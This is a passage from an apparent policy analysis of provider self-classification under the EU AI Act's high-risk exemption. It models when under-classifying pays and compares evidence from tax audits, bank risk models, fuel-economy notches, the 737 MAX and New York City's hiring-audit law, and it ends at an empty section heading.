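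Section 530 also has weaknesses that AI regulators would do well not to copy. A company may be able to defend a misclassification by showing that a quarter of its industry follows the same practice, so a mistake becomes safer as more companies make it. If many sellers of CV tools wrongly claimed the filter, each could cite the others in its defence. The protection also lets a company keep treating the workers as contractors, whereas Article 80 at least requires the AI provider to correct its classification.

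### Counting errors on each side of the boundary

There is often little evidence about a single provider, but a large set of classifications might reveal a pattern. Honest mistakes should put some systems in too strict a tier and others in too lenient a one, while strategic misclassifications should mostly put systems in tiers with lighter obligations.

Suppose an authority independently classifies 100 high-risk systems and 100 others, all close to the boundary, and finds that providers had put 20 in the wrong tier. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the chance that 15 or more of the 20 were classified too low is about 2 percent, so such a result would suggest something other than random error.

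If the authority checks only systems that claimed the exemption, every error it finds will be a system classified too low, so it should also sample systems that did not claim it. It should also compare error rates, because raw counts can mislead when the groups differ in size. With 100 high-risk systems, 900 others and a 10 percent error rate in both groups, 10 systems would be classified too low and 90 too high, and a good deal of cheating could go unnoticed in those totals.

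Even with a good sample, a lopsided result does not prove dishonesty. The table gives the expected number of errors per 100 systems under four invented scenarios.

| What providers do | High-risk systems placed too low | Other systems placed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Make honest errors 10 percent of the time in each direction | 10 | 10 |
| Make the same errors, but one in ten of those who know their system is high-risk lies | 19 | 10 |
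| Make the same errors honestly, but check again only after a "high-risk" result and accept the second answer | 19 | 1 |
| Answer the filter's four conditions honestly, with a 10 percent chance of error on each | 34 | 7 |

The honest providers in the last two rows produce more lopsided errors than the group that includes liars. In the third row, the cause is wishful reading. In the fourth, it is the filter's structure, which gives a system that meets none of the conditions four chances of a wrong exemption. A system that meets exactly one condition ends up too high only if the provider misses that condition and makes no mistake on the other three. (The calculation assumes independent errors and a correct answer on profiling.)

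A biased classification tool can also skew errors toward the lower tier, for instance by treating a skipped profiling question as a "no". But if worried lawyers push borderline products into the high-risk tier, their errors can offset those of dishonest firms and hide the evasion in the totals.

The authority can examine where each error arose. If the provider entered accurate facts into a checker and received the wrong tier, the tool is at fault. If the facts were wrong, the authority can compare them with what the provider told its customers. A provider that gave everyone the same mistaken description may well have believed it. The authority has more reason to doubt that the error was honest if the provider wrote in the register that its product "extracts data from CVs" but told recruiters that it "finds your best candidates".

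## When choosing a lower tier pays

Critics of self-classification expect providers to abuse it because under-classification is profitable. Their argument depends on four claims, all of which must be true: high-risk status is expensive, the provider knows more about its product than any authority does, the rule leaves room for judgement, and the expected penalty is smaller than the saving.

The Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, calls the exemption filter an "assessment-based loophole". She considers its conditions "very vague and far reaching" and warns that authorities may lack the time and resources to test providers' claims. Early drafts of the AI Act had no such filter, and she would have preferred the tier to depend only on intended use. Wachter also finds it uncommon for the EU to let products onto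 the market without central approval, which overstates the contrast because makers of many toys and machines also declare their own products compliant.

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argues nearly the opposite in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper supported by the technology industry association CCIA Europe. He says the Act regulates too much. A tool that finds duplicate records can count as high-risk merely because of the sector it serves, and the provider must then show why it should be exempt. But Ebers also describes a "sharp rift" between the high-risk tier and the largely unregulated tiers below it, which gives providers a reason to care which tier their systems fall into.

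### What high-risk status costs

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000, or add 17 percent to development costs. These two figures match only for a system that costs about €2.35 million to develop. The 17 percent comes from a 2021 study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues. Their example system cost €170,000, so compliance added about €29,000. The €400,000 appears to combine the same study's highest estimate for building a quality management system from scratch (€330,000) with a year's upkeep (about €71,000). A company that already has such a system would pay much less.

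The official estimate is lower still. The figures in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) add up to at most about €17,500 per provider, including verification.

The official estimate is probably too low for many small firms. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, report on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. The head of a medical AI start-up told them that a firm in a high-risk field has to hire a regulatory officer "from day one". A few months of that person's salary would exceed the official estimate. But companies that want lighter rules have a reason to stress the cost, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, calls the official savings estimates for the 2025 amendments "overly simplistic and one-sided".

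Complying with the high-risk requirements may also bring in business that offsets the cost. Hacker and colleagues found that tenders and customer requests increasingly mention compliance. One company that sells a tool for writing medical letters had seen tenders requiring that a product "currently and in the future meets all legal requirements that may apply". However, a provider that claims the exemption filter could also sign that clause, because it believes, or says it believes, that the high-risk requirements do not apply to it. The clause would matter later if an authority rejected the classification and the customer sued for breach of contract. Some customers may even prefer a product outside the high-risk tier, since companies also reported clients who hesitate to use AI for fear of legal trouble.

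### A jump in cost at the boundary

In economics, a "notch" is a point where a small change in a measured quantity causes a jump in duties or costs. A compute threshold is a notch because a slightly longer training run can move a model into a higher tier. The exemption filter has no numerical scale, but it creates a similar jump when one new feature triggers all the high-risk duties.

Suppose the CV firm's table tool is exempt, and adding the column for "years of relevant experience" would make it high-risk. The column would earn the firm €8,000, and compliance would cost €17,500. The firm has three options:

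- Add the column and comply, for a loss of €9,500.
- Leave the column out and gain nothing.
- Add the column and keep claiming the exemption. If there is a 1 percent chance that an authority will catch the firm, fine it €500,000 and make it comply, the expected cost is €5,175. The firm comes out €2,825 ahead on average.

To stay in a lower tier, an honest firm would leave out a feature that its customers want, even if making the feature safe would cost less than €8,000, while a dishonest firm would add it without disclosing it. Under other tiered rules, firms also cluster on the cheaper side of thresholds where their costs jump.

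### What the provider knows

The CV firm knows how its software decides which jobs are relevant, but an authority may see only a short entry in the EU database. A false description is therefore hard for outsiders to detect.

Providers often know little about what happens after the sale. Jungheinrich, a German maker of forklift trucks that uses AI in its business, told Hacker and colleagues that a provider cannot give its customers all the information they need, because it does not know what they will use the product for. If recruiters stop reading after the first thirty rows of a sorted table, for example, the employer will probably find out before the software firm does. An authority can therefore learn things from customers that the provider does not know. Competitors may also come forward, since a firm that has paid for compliance has good reason to report a rival that hasn't.

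### Room for judgement

A civil society group told Hacker and colleagues that the unclear limits of the filter sounded "like a loophole to opt out". The interviews also provide some of the most direct evidence so far that companies act strategically. Some describe their products in ways that make them look less exposed to regulation, often by stressing distinctions the Act does not recognise, and wait for clearer rules before settling on a classification. Others delay compliance because no authority is enforcing the Act.

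The study does not report how many companies do this. The interviews took place in September and October 2025, before the high-risk duties applied to anyone, so waiting was lawful. Describing a product favourably is also ordinary marketing until somebody relies on the description to claim a lower tier.

Official guidance should make such claims harder to defend. The law firm Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects the Commission's non-binding guidelines to become a benchmark for market surveillance. If the guidelines include an example that closely matches a product, a provider that ignored it will struggle to claim an honest mistake. But a dishonest provider could also use the example to learn which words to avoid, and the guidelines would do little to settle the classification of a product that resembles none of their examples.

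### The expected penalty

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modeled crime as a choice in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and size of the punishment. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this idea to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer pays tax at rate t on declared income and, if the tax office investigates, a higher rate s on any concealed income. If the chance of an investigation is p, hiding one euro saves t and costs p × s on average, so hiding some income pays when p × s is less than t. If the tax rate is 30 percent and the penalty rate is 60 percent, it pays as long as the chance of an investigation is below 50 percent.

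A taxpayer can hide a little income or a lot, but a provider has to choose one tier or the other. Let C be the cost of complying with the high-risk duties, F the fine, and p the chance that an authority catches a provider that has under-classified its system. A provider that complies from the start pays C. A provider that under-classifies pays nothing if it escapes, and C + F if it doesn't, because it must then comply as well. Its expected cost is p(C + F), so under-classification pays when:

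**p < C / (C + F)**

The table gives this break-even chance of being caught for the highest official cost estimate and for the €400,000 figure. Under-classification pays if the real chance is lower.

| Fine | Compliance costs €17,500 | Compliance costs €400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| €15 million | 0.12% | 2.6% |
| €500,000 | 3.4% | 44% |
| €60,000, the maximum for a small firm with a turnover of €2 million | 23% | 87% |
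| No fine | 100% | 100% |

The critics' argument is strong if compliance costs €400,000 and fines are far below the legal maximum. It is much weaker under the official estimate, where a 3.4 percent chance of a €500,000 fine is enough to remove the profit from choosing a lower tier. This is the chance of being caught at any time while the product is on sale, so about 0.7 percent a year would be enough over five years.

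The bottom row may describe many real cases because Article 80 makes fines depend heavily on intent. If an authority could prove intent against one in ten of the providers it caught, the expected fine after detection would fall from €500,000 to €50,000, weakening deterrence as much as a 90 percent cut in the fine. On the official cost estimate, the break-even chance would rise from 3.4 to 26 percent.

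### Losses beyond the fine

A provider that is found out may lose more in business than in fines. Suppose the CV firm pays no fine but loses a contract that would have earned it €200,000. On the official cost estimate, the break-even chance of discovery falls from 100 to 8 percent. For a small company with one or two large customers, the risk of losing one may be a stronger deterrent than the penalties in Article 99. This depends on customers finding out and caring, and a customer that has built its hiring process around the tool may prefer a quiet correction.

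Liability to the people a system harms is a less certain deterrent. Wachter argues that the EU's liability proposals concentrated on material harm, such as injury or damaged property, and neglected harms such as bias. The Commission has since withdrawn one of those proposals, the AI Liability Directive. A job applicant who suffers discrimination may have a claim under other laws, but usually against the employer. The employer may recover some of the damages from the software firm if their contract allows it.

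### What the model leaves out

The formula treats compliance as a single payment, although some of the cost recurs every year. A provider caught in its third year keeps what it saved in the first two. It may also withdraw the product instead of paying to make it compliant, so the formula can overstate the cost of being caught.

The formula also assumes that a provider cares only about the average outcome. If a €500,000 fine would bankrupt a small firm, it may comply even when under-classifying would save it money on average. But a firm with few assets cannot lose more than it owns, so raising its fine above that amount adds little deterrence. Providers also have to guess their chance of being caught, because there is no enforcement record to estimate it from.

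Competition can make compliance more expensive than the formula implies. The head of research at Empion, a company that makes hiring software, told Hacker and colleagues that firms trying to comply were at a clear disadvantage to those that ignored the rules. If rivals can charge less because they have under-classified their products, an honest firm pays for compliance and also loses customers. Empion had nevertheless started early on risk analyses and documentation, which it regards as good engineering practice.

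As Empion's choice suggests, the model also leaves out the many companies that obey the law without working out whether it pays. It predicts their behavior poorly, and it does not estimate how many other companies would cheat. It also does not cover avoidance that holds up legally.

### When fines push systems into too high a tier

Raising fines deters dishonest providers but can also frighten honest ones into over-classification, which means placing a system in a higher tier than the rules require. Suppose the CV firm believes its table tool is exempt. It sees a 1 percent chance that an authority will examine the tool and, if that happens, a 20 percent chance that the authority will disagree. If the firm expects a €15 million fine, claiming the exemption has an expected cost of about €30,000 (0.2 × 0.01 × €15,017,500). Paying €17,500 to comply looks cheaper, even though the tool is probably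 exempt. If the firm expects a €500,000 fine instead, claiming the exemption costs only about €1,000 on average, so the firm would claim it.

Over-classification wastes money and can keep useful products off the market. Providers too nervous to use the exemption available to them would worsen the over-regulation that Ebers criticises. Hacker and colleagues found companies that limit or avoid high-risk AI even when this loses them business. These companies are cautious about the high-risk tier, but the study does not report how often firms place exempt systems in it.

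Article 80's leniency towards genuine mistakes eases the pressure on honest firms, but dishonest providers can use it to avoid fines if an authority can't prove their intent. Better evidence of intent, such as evidence of how a provider reached its decision, would let authorities fine dishonest providers more often and reassure honest ones.

### The case for letting providers decide

Self-classification lets a provider release a product without waiting for an official decision. This matters for software, which can change many times in the months an approval might take. The start-up head whom Hacker and colleagues interviewed said the outside assessors for medical devices were overworked and too few to meet demand. Requiring prior approval for every AI system could create a similar queue and delay harmless products along with dangerous ones.

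Self-classification also has the advantage of using the provider's knowledge of its own system, when the provider is honest and understands the rule. An engineer at the CV firm can tell in a minute whether the software estimates relevant experience, while an official might need days to find out.

Member states named many authorities late, and those authorities are not ready to take over the work. Some of the companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed did not know whom to ask for guidance.

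The staffing argument is stronger against approving every AI system in advance than against reviewing only those whose providers claim the exemption filter. The Commission expected about 1,485 companies to use the filter. If each had one such system and an official spent a week on it, the reviews would require about 33 full-time staff across the EU. Even ten times as many systems would require only about 330 staff, or roughly 12 per member state.

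## How firms classify themselves under other tiered rules

A formula can show when a firm would gain from under-classifying itself, but not how many firms do so. Tax offices, bank supervisors and car regulators have applied tiered rules for decades, often relying on facts that the firms supply. Economists have used data from these agencies to study what firms do near the boundaries between tiers.

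A firm can reach a lower tier by changing its product, misreporting it, or changing only the product's description. Some of the studies show which of these happened.

### How researchers measure bunching

Bunching is an excess of firms or products just on the cheaper side of a notch, the point where duties or costs jump. To measure it, researchers must estimate how many firms would be there if the notch did not exist. The usual method has five steps:

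1. Sort the firms into narrow bins by the quantity that sets the tier, such as revenue, and count the firms in each bin.
2. Leave out the bins around the notch and fit a smooth curve to the others.
3. Extend the curve across the gap to get the expected number of firms in each missing bin.
4. Subtract the expected counts from the real ones. If firms are avoiding the higher tier, there will be too many just below the notch and too few just above it.
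5. Widen the gap on the upper side and refit the curve until the excess and the shortfall are about equal. This assumes that the firms missing from one side have moved to the other.

The size of the response is then:

**average response = (excess firms ÷ expected firms per bin) × width of a bin**

Suppose the bins are €100,000 wide, the curve predicts 1,000 firms per bin near the notch, and the bins just below the notch together hold 940 more firms than predicted. The excess is 0.94 times the predicted number of firms per bin, so the average response is 0.94 × €100,000, or €94,000.

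The method depends on the curve being smooth without the notch, and a second rule with the same boundary would distort the estimate. The method alone also cannot show whether firms below the boundary are really that small or only report that they are.

### Spanish firms just under €6 million

Spain's tax authority has a special unit that monitors firms reporting annual revenue above about €6 million. The unit has more auditors per firm than the rest of the authority, and its auditors are more experienced. Tax rates and filing requirements are the same above and below the threshold, so a firm that stays below it mainly avoids closer attention.

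Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, applied the bunching method to 285,570 firms that reported revenue of €3 million to €9 million between 1995 and 2007. They found a clear excess of firms just under the line. The average reduction in reported revenue was €94,000, or 1.6 percent of revenue, counting firms that could have gained by reporting less but did not. Firms that did report less lowered their reported revenue by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000.

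To find out whether these firms had shrunk or misreported, the researchers compared the firms' spending on materials and wages with their reported revenue. A firm that deliberately produces less to stay under the line is usually more efficient than firms that are naturally that size, so it spends less on both per euro of revenue. A firm that hides revenue still has to buy materials and pay staff for everything it produces, so both costs look high relative to the revenue it reports. Firms can also overstate materials and understate wages to save on other taxes. Each explanation predicts a different jump in these spending ratios between firms just below the line and firms just above it.

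| Explanation | Materials as a share of revenue, crossing the line upwards | Wages as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Firms produced less | Rises | Rises |
| Firms hid revenue only | Falls | Falls |
| Firms hid revenue, overstated materials and understated wages | Falls | Rises |
| Actual data | Falls from almost 80 to 78 percent | Rises from 10 to 11 percent |

The data are consistent with false reporting and rule out lower production as the only explanation for firms' response. They do not show which firms lied, and some may have split into two companies instead.

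Firms also avoided the unit more in sectors where auditors could check sales more easily. The response was roughly twice as large in sectors such as metal manufacturing, which sell mostly to other businesses, as among retailers, restaurants and hotels. Business customers record their purchases to claim tax back, so auditors can compare those records with the seller's.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching below the revenue limit for the small-firm corporate tax rate, which was the obvious alternative explanation for the bunching. That rate was five percentage points lower, and its revenue limit rose from €1.5 million to €8 million over the period. These firms apparently went to more trouble to avoid auditors than to get a lower tax rate. An AI tier that brings inspections could likewise deter a provider with something to hide, even if the paperwork cost very little.

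### German banks and their own risk models

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the older rules, an ordinary company loan required the same share of capital however safe the borrower was. Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. A bank needed more capital if it estimated a higher chance that a borrower would default within a year.

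Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied 1,603 German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Only 45 adopted the new approach, but these were the largest and made about half of the loans. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it, so the banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages. For several years, these banks estimated the chance of default for loans under both approaches, but the capital required depended on those estimates only for the loans they had already moved.

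Suppose a machine-tool maker borrows from two of these banks, and only the first has moved its loan to the new approach. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default within the year, but only the first can hold less capital by estimating a lower chance. Comparing loans to the same company in the same year, the researchers found that estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they determined required capital. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

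The lower estimates were not more accurate. Among the loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated chance of default was 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of borrowers defaulted. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of the loans under the new approach, an increase of 76 percent. The banks also charged higher interest on loans under the new approach, which suggests they knew these loans were risky.

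Because the comparison uses the same borrower and year, a recession or a bad year for one industry can't explain the difference. The gap was also widest where a low estimate saved the most capital, and estimates were lower at banks with less capital to spare. It is harder to rule out that borrowers went to whichever bank's model gave them the lowest risk estimate, so that the bank's honest mistakes ended up in the data. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but they think the interest rates suggest the banks knew about the risk.

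The extra bias came from new loans. Banks did not lower their default estimates for existing loans when these moved to the new approach, a change supervisors would probably have noticed. In 2009, estimates fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. One possible reason is that loan officers left out unfavourable information that was hard to put into numbers, such as doubts about a company's managers. Such omissions change the report without making any single entry provably false, and the paper contains no accusation of fraud against the banks.

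The supervisors had approved the models and required banks to check them every year. But the supervisors examined the models one at a time, which left few defaults to learn from for each model, and did not see the interest rates.

### Fifteen banks rating the same loans

Large American loans often come from several banks, each lending part of the money. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses regulators' records of 14,870 such loans from 2010 to 2013. Fifteen banks reported their own estimates of the borrowers' chance of default. The paper compares each bank's estimate with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter.

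One bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median and another's were 69 percent above it. More banks tended to give high estimates than low ones, so the study does not show that the industry as a whole understated risk. The low estimates came mainly from banks that were short of capital. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates of the chance of default were on average 0.07 percentage points lower, which is substantial given that the median estimate was 0.7 percent.

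Plosser and Santos found the same pattern when they tracked each bank's estimates as its own capital rose and fell. This comparison removes any lasting difference in attitude, such as banks with little capital being less cautious and sincerely believing that their borrowers are safe. The pattern was stronger for larger loans and for loans to privately held companies, whose risk is harder for outsiders to judge. It was also at least as strong among the lead banks that arrange a loan. Lead banks have less choice about taking part, so this is evidence against the idea that banks join only loans they are unusually optimistic about.

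The practical effect is less certain. The 2014 paper says the bias could change the capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by as much as 33 percent, while the slides for *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* say it could reduce risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements depend, by up to 20 percent. The study compares banks only with each other, so it can't show whether the median was right. Some of the banks were still on a trial run, and their estimates did not yet officially determine their capital.

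The two banking studies support each other because they have different weaknesses. The German study compares estimates with actual defaults but must account for the order in which banks moved their loans. The American study avoids that problem by comparing several banks' ratings of the same loan.

### Cars just past a tax boundary

The US Gas Guzzler Tax applies to cars with poor fuel economy and rises in steps. Since 1991, a car rated at 14.4 miles per gallon has been taxed $5,400, and one rated at 14.5 has been taxed $4,500. Manufacturers know roughly what a design's fuel economy will be long before they learn its official rating, so they can make small adjustments late in development.

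Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, examined 1,221 taxed models from 1991 to 2009. Of the 249 right next to a boundary, 150 had the rating that just earned the lower tax and 99 had the rating that just missed it. If both ratings were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. The response was stronger at 22.5 miles per gallon, where the tax ends. The researchers used the shape of the overall distribution to estimate that 57 percent of the models within one mile per gallon of this line would be above it, but 82 percent were.

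Light trucks with similar fuel economy, which are exempt from the tax, showed no excess of ratings ending in .5, and neither did the more efficient cars. This is evidence against an engineering quirk as the cause of the excess among taxed cars.

Canada also introduced stepped fuel-economy taxes and rebates in March 2007, apparently to carmakers' surprise. The 2007 models were already in production, but manufacturers could still adjust the 2008 ones. Among models that had been close to a better bracket and whose fuel economy then changed, Sallee and Slemrod found 26 that landed at or just past the boundary and only three that fell just short.

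Carmakers mostly seem to have changed the product. Engineers and officials told the researchers that manufacturers do make late changes of this kind, which can include lighter parts, low-friction lubricants and panels that smooth the airflow under the car. A manufacturer could also repeat the test and hope for a better result, but US rules require it to report every valid test and average them. (Developers who test an AI model several times would find such a rule inconvenient.)

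Some changes help more in the test than on the road. Certain cars with manual gearboxes make the driver shift from first gear straight to fourth at some speeds. Many people believe the feature exists to reduce the tax, and companies sell kits to disable it. The car's rating is legitimate, but it comes from a test with the feature working, so it doesn't describe a car fitted with the kit.

Manufacturers could also move vehicles out of the taxed category. As the tax applied to more cars in the mid-1980s, the market share of cars rated between 20 and 22.5 miles per gallon fell sharply, while the share of light trucks with the same ratings rose. Sallee interprets this as carmakers designing vehicles to qualify as trucks, as later happened with the PT Cruiser under a different fuel-economy rule.

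### Heavier cars in Japan

In Japan, a car's fuel-economy target drops in steps as its weight increases, so a manufacturer can get an easier target by adding a few kilograms to a car just below a step. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used the bunching method to show that manufacturers made cars heavier in response. Their data covered ten years and two rule changes, according to E2e, an energy-efficiency research group.

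In an early draft, Ito and Sallee estimated that 10 percent of Japanese vehicles bunched at the weight steps where the legal target drops. Buyers' preferences for certain weights would not explain an excess exactly at those steps. Heavier cars do more damage in a collision, and they estimated in the same draft that the added weight caused about $1,500 of harm for each altered car sold, or $700 million a year.

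These carmakers reported the weights correctly, but they had changed their vehicles in a way that made them more dangerous to other people. Legislators had used weight as a stand-in for how hard a target would be to meet, and manufacturers adjusted the weight. An AI rule has the same weakness if it sorts products by a feature that is easy to change and only loosely related to harm.

### The hazard class of the 737 MAX software

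Aircraft makers have to judge how bad each possible failure would be and propose a class for it. US guidance ranks serious failures as "major", "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A major failure may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. The class also determines how much analysis the manufacturer has to do.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem, and tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off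 several alarms. In the two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the crews faced the unintended activation and the alarms together.

According to the Indonesian investigators of the first crash, the "major" class meant that Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous failure analyses required for higher classes. Those analyses would have drawn attention to the software's reliance on one sensor. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a 2012 simulator session and called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, about this result.

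In 2016, after the early safety work, Boeing also extended the software to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that some FAA test pilots knew about these changes but key certification engineers did not.

Minutes of a 2013 meeting, published by the House committee, show that Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Pilot training had its own tiers, and Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived an FAA group about the software's wider range. That group decides on pilot training, so the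 admission doesn't establish that Boeing deliberately chose the wrong hazard class.

The MCAS case shows in detail how a classification can reduce scrutiny, but it has no comparison group. Investigators looked closely at MCAS because the aircraft crashed, and nobody has examined a random sample of hazard classes to see how many were too low. The FAA might also have missed the problem under a higher class. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before letting the manufacturer approve critical design features itself.

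### Platforms that count their own users

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks they pose to society, pay for independent audits and contribute to the cost of supervision. Every platform except the smallest must publish its own user count every six months. The Commission decides which platforms belong in the top tier. It may ask a platform how it calculated its count, or use other information.

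A user is anyone who sees content on the service, with or without an account. A platform should count a person with a phone and a laptop once and exclude automated programs, but if it does not track its visitors, it can only estimate how many are duplicates or automated. It also has to decide which parts of its service count, since private messaging does not.

Two platforms show how much these choices matter. Telegram, which combines private chats with public channels, reported 41 million users in February 2024. Its next update said only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million. The online shop Zalando reported more than 83 million users but argued that only about 31 million of them counted, because the rest had viewed only goods that Zalando sells itself. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which users those were.

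Zalando disclosed its full user figure and disputed the definition, so it did not change its product or its report. Telegram's figure may be correct, and a single platform near the threshold does not show bunching. Only a few dozen platforms have close to 45 million users, which is too few for researchers to fit a reliable curve and test whether more platforms than expected fall just below the threshold.

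The Commission can look beyond the user count a platform reports. It placed Pornhub in the top tier in December 2023, although Pornhub had reported 33 million users early that year, which was below the threshold. But in September 2025, the General Court annulled the supervision fees the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method for estimating users in the wrong kind of legal act.

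### When firms classify themselves accurately

Many firms in these studies reported honestly, or at least did not take an available advantage. In Spain, the estimates imply that about two-thirds of the firms expected to report revenue just above €6 million still did so, although reporting slightly less would have kept them out of the special unit. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez attribute this to the drawbacks of adjusting, which in their model include the work of keeping false accounts, lost business and managers' dislike of lying. They cannot say how much each contributes.

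The same 45 German banks did not show the same downward bias when they estimated risk on loans whose capital requirements did not depend on the estimates, so they evidently could estimate risk reasonably well. Plosser and Santos likewise found low estimates mainly at banks short of capital.

In April 2023, the Commission put the first 19 services in the top tier based on user numbers they had published themselves. Most were household names with far more users than the threshold of 45 million, so a low figure would have been absurd. WhatsApp is a better test because it was just above the threshold. In early 2025 it reported about 46.8 million users for its public channels, which helped put it in the top tier.

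The Korean companies in large business groups, discussed in the section on encoding, offer similar evidence. Very few of them claimed to be small or medium-sized, and a false claim would have been easy to spot because companies in these groups are on an official list.

Firms in these cases were most accurate when a low answer brought them no benefit or when someone else could easily check it. This evidence does not prove that self-classification works under those conditions, because bunching studies detect distortion only near a boundary. For example, a firm with €20 million in revenue that reports €10 million would not show up in the Spanish estimate.

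### How close these cases are to AI

| Case | Similar to AI classification | Different from AI classification |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish firms | The lower tier brings less scrutiny | Customers' invoices give auditors a second record |
| German and American banks | The firm's own assessment determines its burden | Defaults later show how accurate the assessment was |
| Fuel-economy tax | Makers can adjust a product to pass a test | The test is standardised and a regulator can repeat it |
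| Japanese weight classes | The rule relies on a feature that firms can change | Anyone with a scale can check a car's weight |
| 737 MAX | The maker judges how serious a failure would be and how people will respond | The FAA had to certify the aircraft before it carried passengers |
| Platform user counts | The firm decides what to count | The count is public, and outsiders can estimate web traffic |

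The best statistical evidence comes from rules with numerical thresholds, so it applies most directly to AI tiers that also use them. Researchers can't plot the distribution of a qualitative criterion, such as how "preparatory" a hiring tool is. Even for numerical AI thresholds, there may be too few large developers to measure bunching, as with the platforms.

The exemption filter resembles the bank case more closely than the car case. The banks' models required judgement, and supervisors found it hard to prove that any single estimate was wrong. The banks understated risk even though they needed approval for each model and had to compare its estimates with actual defaults every year. An AI provider has more freedom, because it can claim the exemption without approval, and a hiring tool has no equivalent of the yearly default rate to show that it is rejecting good applicants.

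An AI authority could still use the approach of the German study, which inferred what banks really believed from interest rates. Prices and contracts may be just as informative for software. If the CV firm from the earlier sections charges recruiters for each successful hire rather than for each document it processes, that is evidence that its tool does more than copy details into a table.

Boeing assessed a limited function on the 737 MAX and later gave it more power, and key certification engineers did not learn of the change. This sequence of events is the one most likely to recur with AI products, since software keeps changing after release. The CV firm would repeat it if it added the column for "years of relevant experience" without revising its written assessment. The 737 MAX is only one case, so it doesn't show how often manufacturers choose too low a class.

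## Self-classification under AI rules already in force

The evidence from AI rules covers only a few years and comes mainly from one city's hiring law and from governments that classify their own systems. Few cases involve a company choosing the tier of a product it sells.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by race and gender. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The duties fall on employers because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere.

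The employer also decides whether the law covers its tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people.

Suppose the CV firm from the earlier sections sells the same scoring tool to two supermarket chains. The first gives the score 40 percent of the weight, the interview 35 percent and references 25 percent, so it needs an audit. The second gives the interview 40 percent and the score 35 percent, so it needs no audit unless it lets the score overrule its recruiters. Applicants can't see the weights. The first chain could leave the law's scope by swapping the weights of the score and the interview in its hiring policy, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether its recruiters had changed how they decide.

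### 391 employers and 18 audits

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices.

The missing audits do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the rules. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have kept its audit private or posted it where the students did not find it. Employers can also send notices by email or post. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which an investigator can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

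A short calculation shows how little the count reveals. If only covered employers publish audits, then:

**share that publish = share that the law covers × share of those that comply**

The students found that 4.6 percent of employers were both covered by the law and complying with it. That means a compliance rate of 92 percent if the law covers 5 percent of employers, but only 9 percent if it covers half. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, but whether the law covers an employer depends on how much weight the employer gives the software's output.

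The published audits may also overrepresent favorable results. Nearly all of them show impact ratios above 0.8. This ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and US regulators have long treated a figure below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Employers with worse results may have withheld them, although developers also have good reason to tune their tools to stay above 0.8, which could explain the high ratios too.

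Employers had a motive not to publish audits. The city can fine them $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. An employer could therefore avoid the audit even if it expected to pass. Wright and colleagues couldn't establish whether any employer did so, and their study covers only the law's first months.

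### What the State Comptroller found

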